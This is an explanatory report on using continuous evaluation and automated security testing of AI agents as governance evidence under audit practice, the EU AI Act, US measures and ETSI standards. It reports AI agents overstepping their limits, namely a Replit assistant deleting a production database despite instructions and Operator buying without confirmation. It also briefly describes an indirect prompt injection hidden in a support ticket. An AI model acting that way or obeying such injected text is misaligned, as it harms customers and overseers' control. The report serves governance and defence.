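# Continuous Evaluation and Automated Security Testing of AI Agents as Evidence for Governance

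## AI agents, governance programmes and the evidence they need

Continuous evaluation of an AI agent means testing it repeatedly, before release and for as long as it stays in use, to find out whether it behaves as its operator requires. Automated security testing adds large numbers of attacks, which software generates and runs. Organisations that build or run agents need governance evidence to satisfy laws, standards, auditors and customers. This evidence consists of recorded facts that an organisation, auditor or regulator relies on to judge whether a system meets a requirement. Test results can supply part of it. How much they can supply depends on what the agent can do, what the organisation has promised about it, and how long a result stays true after it is recorded.

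### What an agent is and where its risk lies

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools such as email, databases or code execution. Most current agents are built around a large language model. Software called a harness gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The model requests a tool, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to generate the next step, until the task ends. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a governance framework for such systems, describes this loop as plan, act, observe and reflect. According to TechInformed, joint guidance of May 2026 from cybersecurity agencies in five countries similarly describes language models working with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows, and in some systems creating sub-agents for parts of the job.

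A language model without tools produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can itself issue a refund, delete data or send an email. CISA (2026), the United States cybersecurity agency, lists privilege escalation (a system gaining more access than its operator granted), emergent behaviour and gaps in accountability among the new risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) therefore distinguishes between model output, agent decision and agent action. It adds "action control" to ordinary access control, which governs which data a system may read. Action control governs what the system may infer, which tools it may call and what it may carry out, at the moment it acts. For example, an agent could be allowed to read a customer's record but not to email it to anyone.

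AI agents have already caused harm. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They object to judging agents by average task success, because a badly formatted answer and a deleted file both count as one failed task. They therefore checked each full run in a simulated customer-service benchmark for unauthorised changes, wrong transaction amounts, missing identity checks and cases where the simulated customer had persuaded the agent to bypass a policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common breach across all the models. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails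 unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable where nobody does.

A hypothetical company runs a customer-support agent that reads incoming tickets, looks up customer records in a database and sends replies by email. The agent must disclose a customer's personal data only to that customer. It could break this requirement by opening the wrong record for a common surname, or by answering a fraudster who writes in under a customer's name. A ticket could also contain text that the agent treats as a command, such as a request to append the last ten customers' addresses to the reply. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. In each case the reply might be courteous, well written and helpful to the person who receives it, so a quality score on the text could miss the breach. To find it, an evaluator needs to know whose data went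 to whom and needs the trajectory, which is the full record of one run with its inputs, model outputs, tool calls and their results.

### What a governance programme consists of

A governance programme is an organisation's standing arrangement for deciding what an AI agent may do and checking that it stays within those limits. It starts with requirements from law, standards, contracts or the organisation's own policy. Each requirement needs at least one control, a measure meant to keep a risk within limits, such as a permission check, a filter or a human approval step. Khan and colleagues derive controls from requirements using a risk register that lists each capability of the agent, the risk attached to it and a scenario in which the risk comes true. In their worked example, a hospital agent could leak identifiable data while summarising a case history. The resulting controls include read-only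 access to records, a block on records of patients whom the requesting clinician does not treat, and a clinician's approval for any change of treatment.

The support company could do the same. Its database could return only the record of the verified customer who opened the ticket. A filter could hold back any outgoing email that contains another person's data, and staff could approve replies to addresses not on file. The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, could also forbid disclosure, but it is a weaker control than the database restriction because it works only when the model follows it. Ordinary code enforces the database restriction and withholds other customers' records whatever the model requests.

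Controls need people who are responsible for them. The framework in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) assigns each agent an owner, an escalation path for failures and rules for its retirement. Without a named owner, nobody has the duty to read the alert from a failed test. Reviews establish whether the controls work. Under the *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) created for managing security and privacy risk, an organisation selects its assessors and approves the assessment plan before any assessment starts. After the assessors report, the organisation repairs the deficiencies they found and draws up a plan of action with milestones.

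In the last component, someone with authority decides whether to release the agent, narrow its permissions, pause it or retire it. The other components have little point without this decision. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a pilot to production. Official advice for agents is similar. Computer Weekly lists the main recommendations of Singapore's framework for agentic AI as limits on autonomy and on access to data and tools, checkpoints for human approval, baseline testing and continuous monitoring. The Singaporean authority IMDA also warns there of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably in the past. At the support company, a member of staff who has approved four thousand harmless replies may approve the next one without reading it,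 and the approval log would still look perfect.

### Documents, design and operation

If an auditor asks the company to show that it meets its requirement on personal data, the company could provide three kinds of evidence, which differ a good deal in what they can show.

The first and easiest evidence to produce is documents, such as a privacy policy, a risk register, minutes of a review or a signed approval. They show that the company has adopted a rule and made somebody responsible for it. Auditors need them because they cannot test a control against an unwritten requirement. But an agent can still disclose information freely when the company has a policy on disclosure. Auditors have long experience of this gap between policy and practice. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US industry body, warned auditors that verifying a sign-off gives little or no evidence by itself that the control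 behind it is effective. The auditor has to examine which discrepancies the reviewer identified, how the reviewer investigated them and what the reviewer concluded.

To inspect a system's design, the auditor reads the code of the permission check, the configuration of the filter and the list of tools, and asks whether these controls would meet the requirement if they worked as intended. The distinction between design and operation comes from financial audit, where the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of US listed companies. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, a control has a deficiency in design if it would miss its objective even when it operates exactly as designed. For example, if the support agent's permission check accepts whatever customer number appears in the ticket without verifying it,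 anyone who knows a number can obtain the record even when the check runs as designed. Inspection can catch this flaw before any testing, but it cannot show whether a sound check runs on the live system, or whether a newer tool reaches the database by another route.

Tests of operation check whether a control works by trying it. A tester sends tickets in a stranger's name, or tickets with hidden instructions, and records what the agent retrieves and sends. The PCAOB ranks audit procedures by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking staff, observing the work, inspecting documents and independently performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough on its own to conclude that a control is effective. NIST likewise distinguishes between whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. NIST's draft handbook, *Assessing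 Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), adds that such assessments "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork".

Two rules from financial audit apply especially strongly to agents. The first is that an auditor must test a control directly and may not infer that it works from the absence of errors in the accounts. Similarly, a year without a complaint about leaked data is weak evidence that the support agent's permission check works. Perhaps nobody tried to get past it, or the people whose data leaked never found out. The second is that a service provider's audit report gives the customer's auditor no evidence that controls work if it describes them but contains no tests of them. A certificate from a vendor of agent software may likewise not show that its controls work if it comes without test results.

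Tests of operation also have limits, because they show only that the control worked in the version tested, on the inputs and attacks tried. The PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control fails than that it works. One leaked address is enough to show that the support agent's control fails, but whether it works is still debatable after a thousand clean replies.

### Why a yearly audit suits agents badly

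All three kinds of evidence become outdated. A point-in-time assessment reaches a conclusion about a past date or period, but readers rely on it for months afterwards. Financial auditors have rules for this gap. They weigh testing over a long period against testing close to the date of their opinion, and if they test early, they must determine what further evidence they need for the remaining months.

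The PCAOB lets auditors use a method called benchmarking for fully automated controls, because software is generally not subject to breakdowns from human failure. An auditor who has tested such a control once may conclude that it remains effective without repeating the test, provided the auditor can verify that the control has not changed and finds that the company's general controls over program changes and access still work. The method suits stable programs, especially purchased ones whose code the customer cannot modify. The PCAOB also notes that the method is vulnerable when a program relies on other data. For example, a program that calculates interest depends on a table of rates.

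An agent's behaviour depends on the model, the system prompt, the tools, the permissions and the data it reads, and any of these can change between two audits. Over one year, the support company might move to a newer model, reword the prompt to make replies friendlier, add a tool that searches old tickets, widen a database permission to fix an urgent fault and import a thousand new help articles. None of these changes would alter the privacy policy, but each could expose someone else's data. Benchmarking is still useful for the permission check, which is ordinary code, because an auditor can verify that nobody has altered it. It is less useful for the instruction in the system prompt, because the same sentence may have a different effect on a different model.

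An unchanged agent can behave differently on the same input. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. Where possible, they set temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. They scored each task's consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that the agent always or never solves scores 1, while one that it solves in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, and recent gains in capability had done little to raise it. The experiment covered two benchmarks with a single harness design for each, so the exact values may not transfer to other agents. Randomness is also only one possible cause of inconsistency. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates it from ambiguous instructions and from variation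 in the plan that the agent adopts. One successful demonstration therefore shows an auditor that the support agent can withhold a stranger's data, but not how often it will.

Khan and colleagues use the term "static guardrail problem" for the mistaken assumption that a system's behaviour stays aligned once it has been certified. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) argues more broadly that retrospective checklists and episodic reviews cannot capture how agents reason and use tools, and that AI assurance should follow information security in moving towards continuous checks on whether controls work. NIST had already restructured its assessment procedures for conventional systems to support automated tools and continuous monitoring.

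Continuous assessment here means repeating the checks on a schedule and after every relevant change, and updating the conclusion each time. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* starts with a map of everything the agent depends on, including models, prompts, tools, permissions and data sources, so that a change to any of them can trigger a new check. The aim is to detect failures before users rely on degraded outputs, not to prove an open-ended agent correct.

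More frequent data does not by itself provide assurance. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) finds gaps in both lifecycle audits and continuous monitoring. Lifecycle audits end in a report or sign-off that nobody updates when the policy, the model or the evidence changes. Continuous monitoring does update its results, but it produces no claim tied to a particular context and no rule for what should happen when the evidence becomes uncertain. A dashboard showing that the support agent passes every check still has this weakness if nobody has decided which failed check should stop the agent from sending email.

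Research on the problem is also limited. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers relevant to validating agents and found 105 mainly about behaviour and only 14 about temporal validity, or whether evidence remains valid over time. They did not assess the papers' quality, and a single reviewer did the screening, but the imbalance is large. A yearly audit can still be useful, because an outsider who examines the whole programme may notice problems that the company's own automated checks are not designed to detect. But the audit alone is not enough evidence for an agent that changed the following week.

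### From requirement to independent review

Making a claim about the support agent that others can rely on takes several steps. The requirement is the sentence about personal data. A measurement makes it countable, for instance as the share of runs in which a reply contains personal data about anyone other than its recipient. A test measures that share under controlled conditions, some of them hostile, and monitoring looks for the same leaks in real tickets after release. Inference extends the results from observed runs to unobserved ones. Even if 500 test runs produced no leaks, the conclusion that the risk of leaks next month is acceptably low would still need an argument.

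A record then documents which version of the agent ran, its inputs and the results. The compliance statement is a claim that this named system meets a named requirement within a stated scope and period. For independent review, someone who did not build the agent and does not profit from a favourable answer examines the statement and the records. Errors in one step easily carry over to later steps. If the measurement counts leaked names but misses account numbers, the statement will be wrong even if every later step is done correctly.

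## What laws, standards and official guidance ask to be shown

Requirements for an agent can come from laws, voluntary standards or government agency guidance. Some of these sources require test results. Others accept a documented process, which is a record that the organisation assigned a task, carried it out and reviewed it. Like the policies and sign-offs described earlier, such a record does not show how the agent behaves.

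### Where agents fall under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places most of its duties on providers, the organisations that develop an AI system and sell it or put it to use under their own name. Deployers, which use a system in their work, have fewer duties. The hypothetical support company would be both if it built its own agent.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks) and, together with its interface, forms an AI system. The agent therefore falls under the rules for systems, and the model inside it falls under the rules for models. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

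The Act's strictest rules for systems apply only to those it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these categories. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft, a system falls under Annex III if its provider intends it for a listed use, even if nobody has used it that way yet, and providers must assess complex and agentic systems as a whole. On that reading, a provider probably could not avoid the classification by splitting a recruitment agent into a CV reader and a ranking tool and claiming that neither is high-risk.

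Annex III does not list answering support tickets, so the high-risk requirements would not apply to the support company. They would apply if the agent also assessed customers' creditworthiness. The company still has duties under the AI Act's transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents that interact with people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies, and it matters more than the AI Act for the company's requirement on customer data. Since 2018, it has required organisations that handle personal data to have, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing their security measures.

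A company that buys an agent and changes its purpose to a high-risk use becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must give the new provider technical documentation and access for testing, and disclose known limitations and failure modes. The original provider is exempt only if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of models and tools for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model may need such an agreement to test the agent properly.

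### When the high-risk requirements apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with an Annex III use and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published for this purpose, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Without such a standard, each provider has to argue for its own interpretation.

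Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt from the requirements until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption may not last long for agents, since their builders often replace models and add tools. The Omnibus does not list which changes to an agent count as significant.

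### What the provider of a high-risk agent must show

The European Commission's *Article 9*, which covers risk management, contains the Act's clearest demand for a test result. Providers must identify foreseeable risks, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, adopt measures against them and judge the remaining risk acceptable. They must test the system at suitable points in development, and always before release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For example, the provider of a credit agent might decide that no more than one run in a thousand may disclose another applicant's data. It must set this limit before the test so that it cannot choose a convenient one after seeing the results.

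The Act requires only that the metrics and thresholds be appropriate to the system's purpose, so two providers of similar credit agents could set very different limits and each defend its own. Article 9 also sets no interval for repeating the tests. Risk management has to continue throughout the system's life, with regular review, and providers must evaluate new risks that appear in data from the system's use. How soon they must test again after changing a prompt or a tool is a matter of judgement.

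Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. It also requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. The attacks to address include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Article 15 does not name indirect prompt injection, but a support ticket with hidden instructions seems to be an input of this kind. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and in the corresponding ones for general-purpose models. One practical difficulty is that Article 15 does not specify how to measure an "appropriate" level.

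*Article 15*, a guide to demonstrating compliance from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the legal article into yes-or-no items, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. An agent that failed half of its robustness tests could still get a "yes" on that item, because the answer only confirms that the reports exist. A reviewer would also need to read the results and compare them with the thresholds.

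Annex IV of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the technical documentation to include the metrics, the test logs and all test reports, which the responsible persons must date and sign. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after release. The documentation may also describe planned changes and include their test reports, which could help a provider that expects to update its agent's model.

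Some providers can meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. Under a rule in that Act, which the Omnibus repeats, authorities treat a high-risk system as meeting this part if it satisfies the Act's essential security requirements and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the cybersecurity that Article 15 requires. Providers still need separate evidence of accuracy and robustness.

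High-risk systems must also record events automatically throughout their life. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help identify risky situations and substantial modifications, support monitoring after release and let deployers monitor the system's operation. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Article 12* prescribes minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include when each use began and ended and who verified the result. It does not specify whether an agent's log must contain every tool call. A log of only the final replies would probably be inadequate, because it could not show that a credit agent had opened the wrong applicant's file.

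Article 72 requires evidence from actual use. In the text reproduced in *Article 72* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. Waiting for complaints would not be enough. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that monitoring should cover interaction with other AI systems where relevant. This could matter for an agent that passes tasks to another company's agent.

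Article 72 has the general start date of 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems and Article 72 is in a different chapter. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty probably has little effect before then. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance on the plan, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

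Whether agents can meet these requirements is disputed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents currently cannot if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. It argues that a provider that cannot trace how its agent has changed cannot tell whether the change is adaptation it anticipated or a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment. The paper's remedy begins with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. Authorities will not be able to confirm or reject this reading in actual cases until the requirements apply.

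For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own conformity and no outside body looks at the tests before release. Among Annex III systems, only certain biometric ones may need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority. Authorities can still investigate after release. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others. The AI Office may inspect premises, order access to a system, require a company to retain its data and appoint independent auditors. It can also fine a company for supplying incorrect or misleading information, which can include careless statements about test results.

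### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 applies to providers of the most capable models, those classed as carrying systemic risk. A model is presumed to carry such risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. According to the Commission's FAQ on agents, a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is designated. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

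Developers can use a code of practice to show how they meet these duties, and its safety and security chapter covers autonomous capabilities and use in agents. The European Union notes in the Omnibus that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on those that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The test results that Article 55 requires are about the model, not the support company's agent. The developer may have tested whether its model resists prompt injection in general, but it has never seen the company's database, permission check or help articles, so the company cannot use those results in place of a test of its own agent.

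### State and federal measures in the United States

The American measures considered here mostly concern developers of frontier models (the most capable models) and their auditors. Illinois SB 315 provides for yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The support company would not need such an audit, even if its agent ran on an audited developer's model. A developer may also release several models between audits, which leaves the gap described earlier.

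In their 2025 versions, California's SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify how AI developers handle risk, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors with rules on their conduct. Neither version prescribed a test for agents. These measures could make an auditor's opinion more credible, but the opinion would still depend on the tests used to reach it.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at the signatory companies. These arrangements are mainly organisational. The auditor could ask for test results, but the accord gives customers no right to see them.

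NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and separate from the agency's older framework for security and privacy. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation evaluates a system before deployment and regularly in operation, and documents its methods and results. NIST sets no thresholds and does not certify compliance. In 2026 it requested information on how to secure AI agents, then started an initiative on agent standards. Neither creates a duty to test, but the resulting standards may later give auditors and customers specific requirements to apply.

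### Voluntary standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which organisations manage their use of AI. Accredited bodies certify organisations against it, usually for three years with a surveillance audit each year. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* distinguishes this certification of organisational governance from tests of a product's performance, assessments of its risks and legal assessments of conformity. An auditor could check whether the support company planned its tests, ran them and followed up failures. But the standard sets no maximum rate of data leaks, so the company could in principle be certified while its agent disclosed data, provided it had recorded the problem and was managing it. Schemes such as AIUC-1 try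 to address this by certifying the agents themselves.

ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard on baseline security for AI models and systems, comes closer to requiring a test result. Developers who adopt it must test models and systems before releasing them. Operators must test before deployment, log actions and monitor the system's behaviour. A major update counts as a new version and needs a new round of security testing. This rule suits agents better than a yearly interval does, but it leaves open whether a reworded system prompt is a major update. A separate ETSI specification, TS 104 008, covers continuous auditing.

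### Government guidance on agents

Security agencies have concentrated on limiting what an agent can do if it misbehaves. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim guidance after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned or unintended actions. According to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, the NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity, separate from those of human users, with short-lived credentials and only the permissions its task needs. It also advises operators to deny network access by default, keep tamper-proof logs and be able to halt an agent immediately.

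The joint guidance of May 2026 from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand goes further, recommending continuous authentication while an agent runs and a central service that decides whether to permit each action. At the support company, this service would check every database query and outgoing email against policy. Neither document has the force of law, but customers can write the recommendations of either into contracts.

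Many of these recommendations are easy to test, although they mostly concern design and an organisation might try to satisfy them with a diagram and a configuration file. The support company could order its agent to stop mid-run and count the emails the agent sends afterwards. An untested halt button gives much weaker evidence. The company could also try to alter a log entry or use an expired credential. Further standards may follow, because the International Telecommunication Union set up a group in July 2026 on trust and identity for people and agents. According to Biometric Update, the group is working on ways to prove that a person or business has authorised an agent to act.

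Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI also recommends testing and monitoring. The UK government's 2026 toolkit on managing AI risk in the public sector calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team" and for logging that makes a system auditable. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, object that the toolkit does not specify how independent these people must be or how much a log proves. Both a colleague on another team and an outside laboratory could count as independent, but a sceptical reader would not trust their results equally.

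### Which instruments require a test result

The table lists the main evidence that each instrument calls for. "Voluntary" means that the instrument itself creates no legal duty.

| Instrument | Whom it addresses | Test result or documented process | Start date or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Test result, against thresholds set beforehand | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
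| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Working logs; no test result | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Test result, in signed reports | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Documented plan and data from use | 2 August 2026 formally; little effect before December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Test result, for the model | 2 August 2025 |
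| GDPR | Organisations handling personal data | Regular testing of security measures, where appropriate | 2018 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly independent audit | 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2025 versions) | Certifiers and auditors | No test prescribed for agents | Proposals in 2025 |
| White House accord | Companies that signed | Documented process, with an external auditor | September 2026, voluntary |
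| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation | Documented process, which an auditor checks | Voluntary |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation | Both, with no thresholds | Voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and operators | Test result, before release and after major updates | Voluntary |
| Five-country and NCSC guidance | Organisations using agents | Mainly controls in place | May and August 2026, voluntary |
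| Singapore's framework | Organisations using agents | Both | Voluntary |

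## Turning a requirement into a measurement

A test produces numbers, but laws and standards mostly use words such as "appropriate" and "consistent". Operationalisation turns a requirement like this into metrics, thresholds and ways of measuring. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), also known as TS 104 008, sets out a method for doing this and for keeping the resulting verdict up to date. ETSI, one of three standards bodies that the European Union officially recognises, proposes the method as one way of meeting the AI Act's duties, but the Act does not require it.

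The method applies to AI systems in general. Many of its examples of evidence, such as model weights and training parameters, come from conventional machine learning. It has no separate category for an agent's tool calls, although its categories of log files, configuration files and intermediate data are broad enough to include them.

### Collecting the requirements

The organisation begins with scoping, in which it collects every requirement that applies to the system, including those from laws, standards, contracts and internal policies, and merges them into one document, the conformity specification. If sources conflict, binding law takes precedence over harmonised standards, which take precedence over industry practice and internal policy. The support company's document might combine the GDPR, the security terms in its customer contracts and its own rule on personal data.

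ETSI sets conditions for including a source. For example, the source must have some authority in its field and must either contain measurable parameters or allow someone to derive them. Auditors must also be able to check parts of it continuously. Automation depends on these conditions, but they could filter out the requirements that are hardest to measure. A legal duty still binds the provider when no metric fits it, so the provider must then show compliance some other way.

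### From quality dimensions to measurements

The organisation next divides the conformity specification into quality dimensions, broad categories such as accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and avoidance of unwanted bias. It documents the risks under each dimension and derives requirements specific enough to test. Every requirement needs at least one metric with a defined unit, and every metric needs a documented measurement method.

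For the support agent, one dimension would be privacy, and one risk would be that a fraudster obtains a customer's address. The derived requirement could be that no email contains personal data about anyone but its verified recipient. The metric would be the share of test runs that break this rule, and the measurement would compare each outgoing email in the trajectory with the customer database.

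ETSI requires the organisation to state how often it will evaluate each requirement and to justify any pass mark by the system's intended use and context. The organisation must also identify known sources of uncertainty, including randomness in the AI system. If the measuring tool contains AI, such as a language model that grades replies, the uncertainty assessment must cover that too. These rules would prevent many careless measurements, but they do not limit how uncertain a result may be or define what counts as a good justification.

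A provider may also accept a risk instead of mitigating it, and the assessment then leaves that risk out. If the support company accepted the risk of hidden instructions in tickets, its agent could pass every automated check without being tested against such an attack. Anyone relying on the result should ask for the list of accepted risks as well as the scores.

The organisation records all these decisions in a machine-readable file, the operationalisation specification, which also configures the software that runs the checks. Stakeholders review and approve the file at the start and again after significant changes to the system, its data or its requirements. The file can also include a query for a supplier's assessment results, such as the model provider's. Reusing these results avoids duplicate work, but a positive result depends on the supplier's own metrics.

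### Assessment cycles and conformity status

After approval, the assessment runs in cycles. A cycle can start with a scheduled review, a system update, or an event such as a drop in performance or a security anomaly. Every deployment of a new model also starts an assessment. The support company would need to include changes to prompts, tools and permissions in its list of triggers. In each cycle, software gathers the evidence, calculates the metrics, compares them with the thresholds and reports any deviations. The organisation corrects the faults, and the next cycle shows whether the corrections worked.

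Each cycle updates the system's conformity status. The system receives or keeps its status if the results stay within the thresholds; otherwise, the responsible party must revoke or adjust it. ETSI allows the verdicts compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant, but gives no rule for separating the last two.

One of the specification's two worked examples shows a failed check. A system forecasts demand for an online retailer, and the risk is data drift, meaning that live data no longer resembles the data used in training. The metric is the population stability index, which is commonly calculated as

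PSI = Σ (*p*<sub>i</sub> − *q*<sub>i</sub>) ln(*p*<sub>i</sub> / *q*<sub>i</sub>),

where *p*<sub>i</sub> and *q*<sub>i</sub> are the shares of live and training data in category *i*. The index is zero when the two distributions match. In the example, the team sets a limit of 0.20 and measures 0.27. The status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)", and the team has eight days to retrain the model.

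The report describes this fault as three consecutive days above the limit, but the metric contains no three-day rule, so a customer could not tell whether the system was conformant on the first of those days. Software that updates a status automatically needs such details written down, because no auditor is there to interpret the metric.

### Three paths to a conformity status

The provider can use the assessment report in three ways, which differ in who judges it:

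| Path | Who judges the report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The provider | The provider records the status and communicates it |
| Third-party assessment | An independent external body | The body reaches its own conclusion and typically attests to it |
| Certification | An accredited certification body, using a report from either of the other paths | The body issues or revokes a certificate |

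A certification body with continuous access to the evidence could issue what ETSI calls a "living certificate", which software renews or revokes as new results arrive. The provider would be liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying the decision rules correctly.

On all three paths, the provider leads the work of turning the requirement into a measurement. An outside auditor verifies or formally accepts the provider's scope and metrics "where applicable", which leaves room for a shallow review. An auditor who accepts the metrics and only checks the results against the thresholds would miss a badly chosen metric. *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) proposed an earlier, stricter version of the method, designed for certification, in which an auditor had to verify the initial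 setup and every later change to it.

### ETSI's example of a support-ticket assistant

The specification's other worked example closely resembles the support company's problem. An assistant reads customer tickets, summarises them and drafts replies for human staff. The risk is that names, email addresses or phone numbers end up in its summaries or logs, and from there in insecure storage or in a reply.

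| Step | Content of the example |
|---|---|
| Conformity specification | No clear-text personal data in outputs and logs, based on Article 15 of the AI Act and Article 25 of the GDPR |
| Quality dimensions | Privacy and accountability |
| Requirement | No clear-text personal data in answers or logs, checked weekly and at every deployment |
| Metric | Proportion of outputs or log entries with detected personal data |
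| Threshold | At most 0.5% |
| Measurement | Automated scan of production logs and sampled outputs, with a model that recognises names and pattern matching for email addresses and phone numbers |
| Report for July 2025 | 0.3%, "pass", status "conformant" |

An outsider can see from these records why the assistant passed, and can therefore dispute the choices behind the result, most obviously the threshold. The requirement permits no personal data, yet the assistant passes at 0.3%, which would be 30 items with detected personal data in a month with 10,000 scanned items. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because detection tools raise false alarms, and that the engineering team documented a rate below 0.5% as acceptable. False alarms justify some tolerance, but the example gives no false-alarm rate for the scanner, so the 30 items could be harmless or could contain 30 people's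 phone numbers. Staff could find out by inspecting the flagged items, and the team could then set a separate limit for confirmed leaks.

The scanner can also miss leaks. If it found only 60% of them and raised no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.3% would mean a true rate of 0.5%. The part that recognises names is an AI model, so the specification's rules call for an assessment of its uncertainty, but the example contains none. Each requirement is also supposed to be traceable to a risk, but the example's records have no entry for risks, which appear only in the introductory description.

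Combining outputs and log entries in one proportion can hide a high rate of personal data in the outputs. Suppose the scan covers 1,000 outputs, of which 20 contain personal data, and 9,000 log entries, of which 10 do. The combined rate is 0.3%, which is under the 0.5% limit, so the assistant passes even though 2% of its outputs contain personal data. Using a separate metric for each would prevent this.

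Detected personal data is also only a proxy for the harm that the requirement is meant to prevent. A draft that greets a customer by name counts as a hit but harms nobody. A summary of another customer's medical complaint could pass the scan if it contained no name, email address or phone number. The metric leaves out who receives the data, which is the central question for the support company.

The example's weekly schedule is another weakness, because a leak could go unnoticed for up to seven days. When it launched the method, ETSI (2026) described it as a framework for detecting non-conformities in real time. A week's delay may be tolerable for drafts that staff read before sending, but less so for an agent that sends its own emails.

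### Trials and earlier attempts

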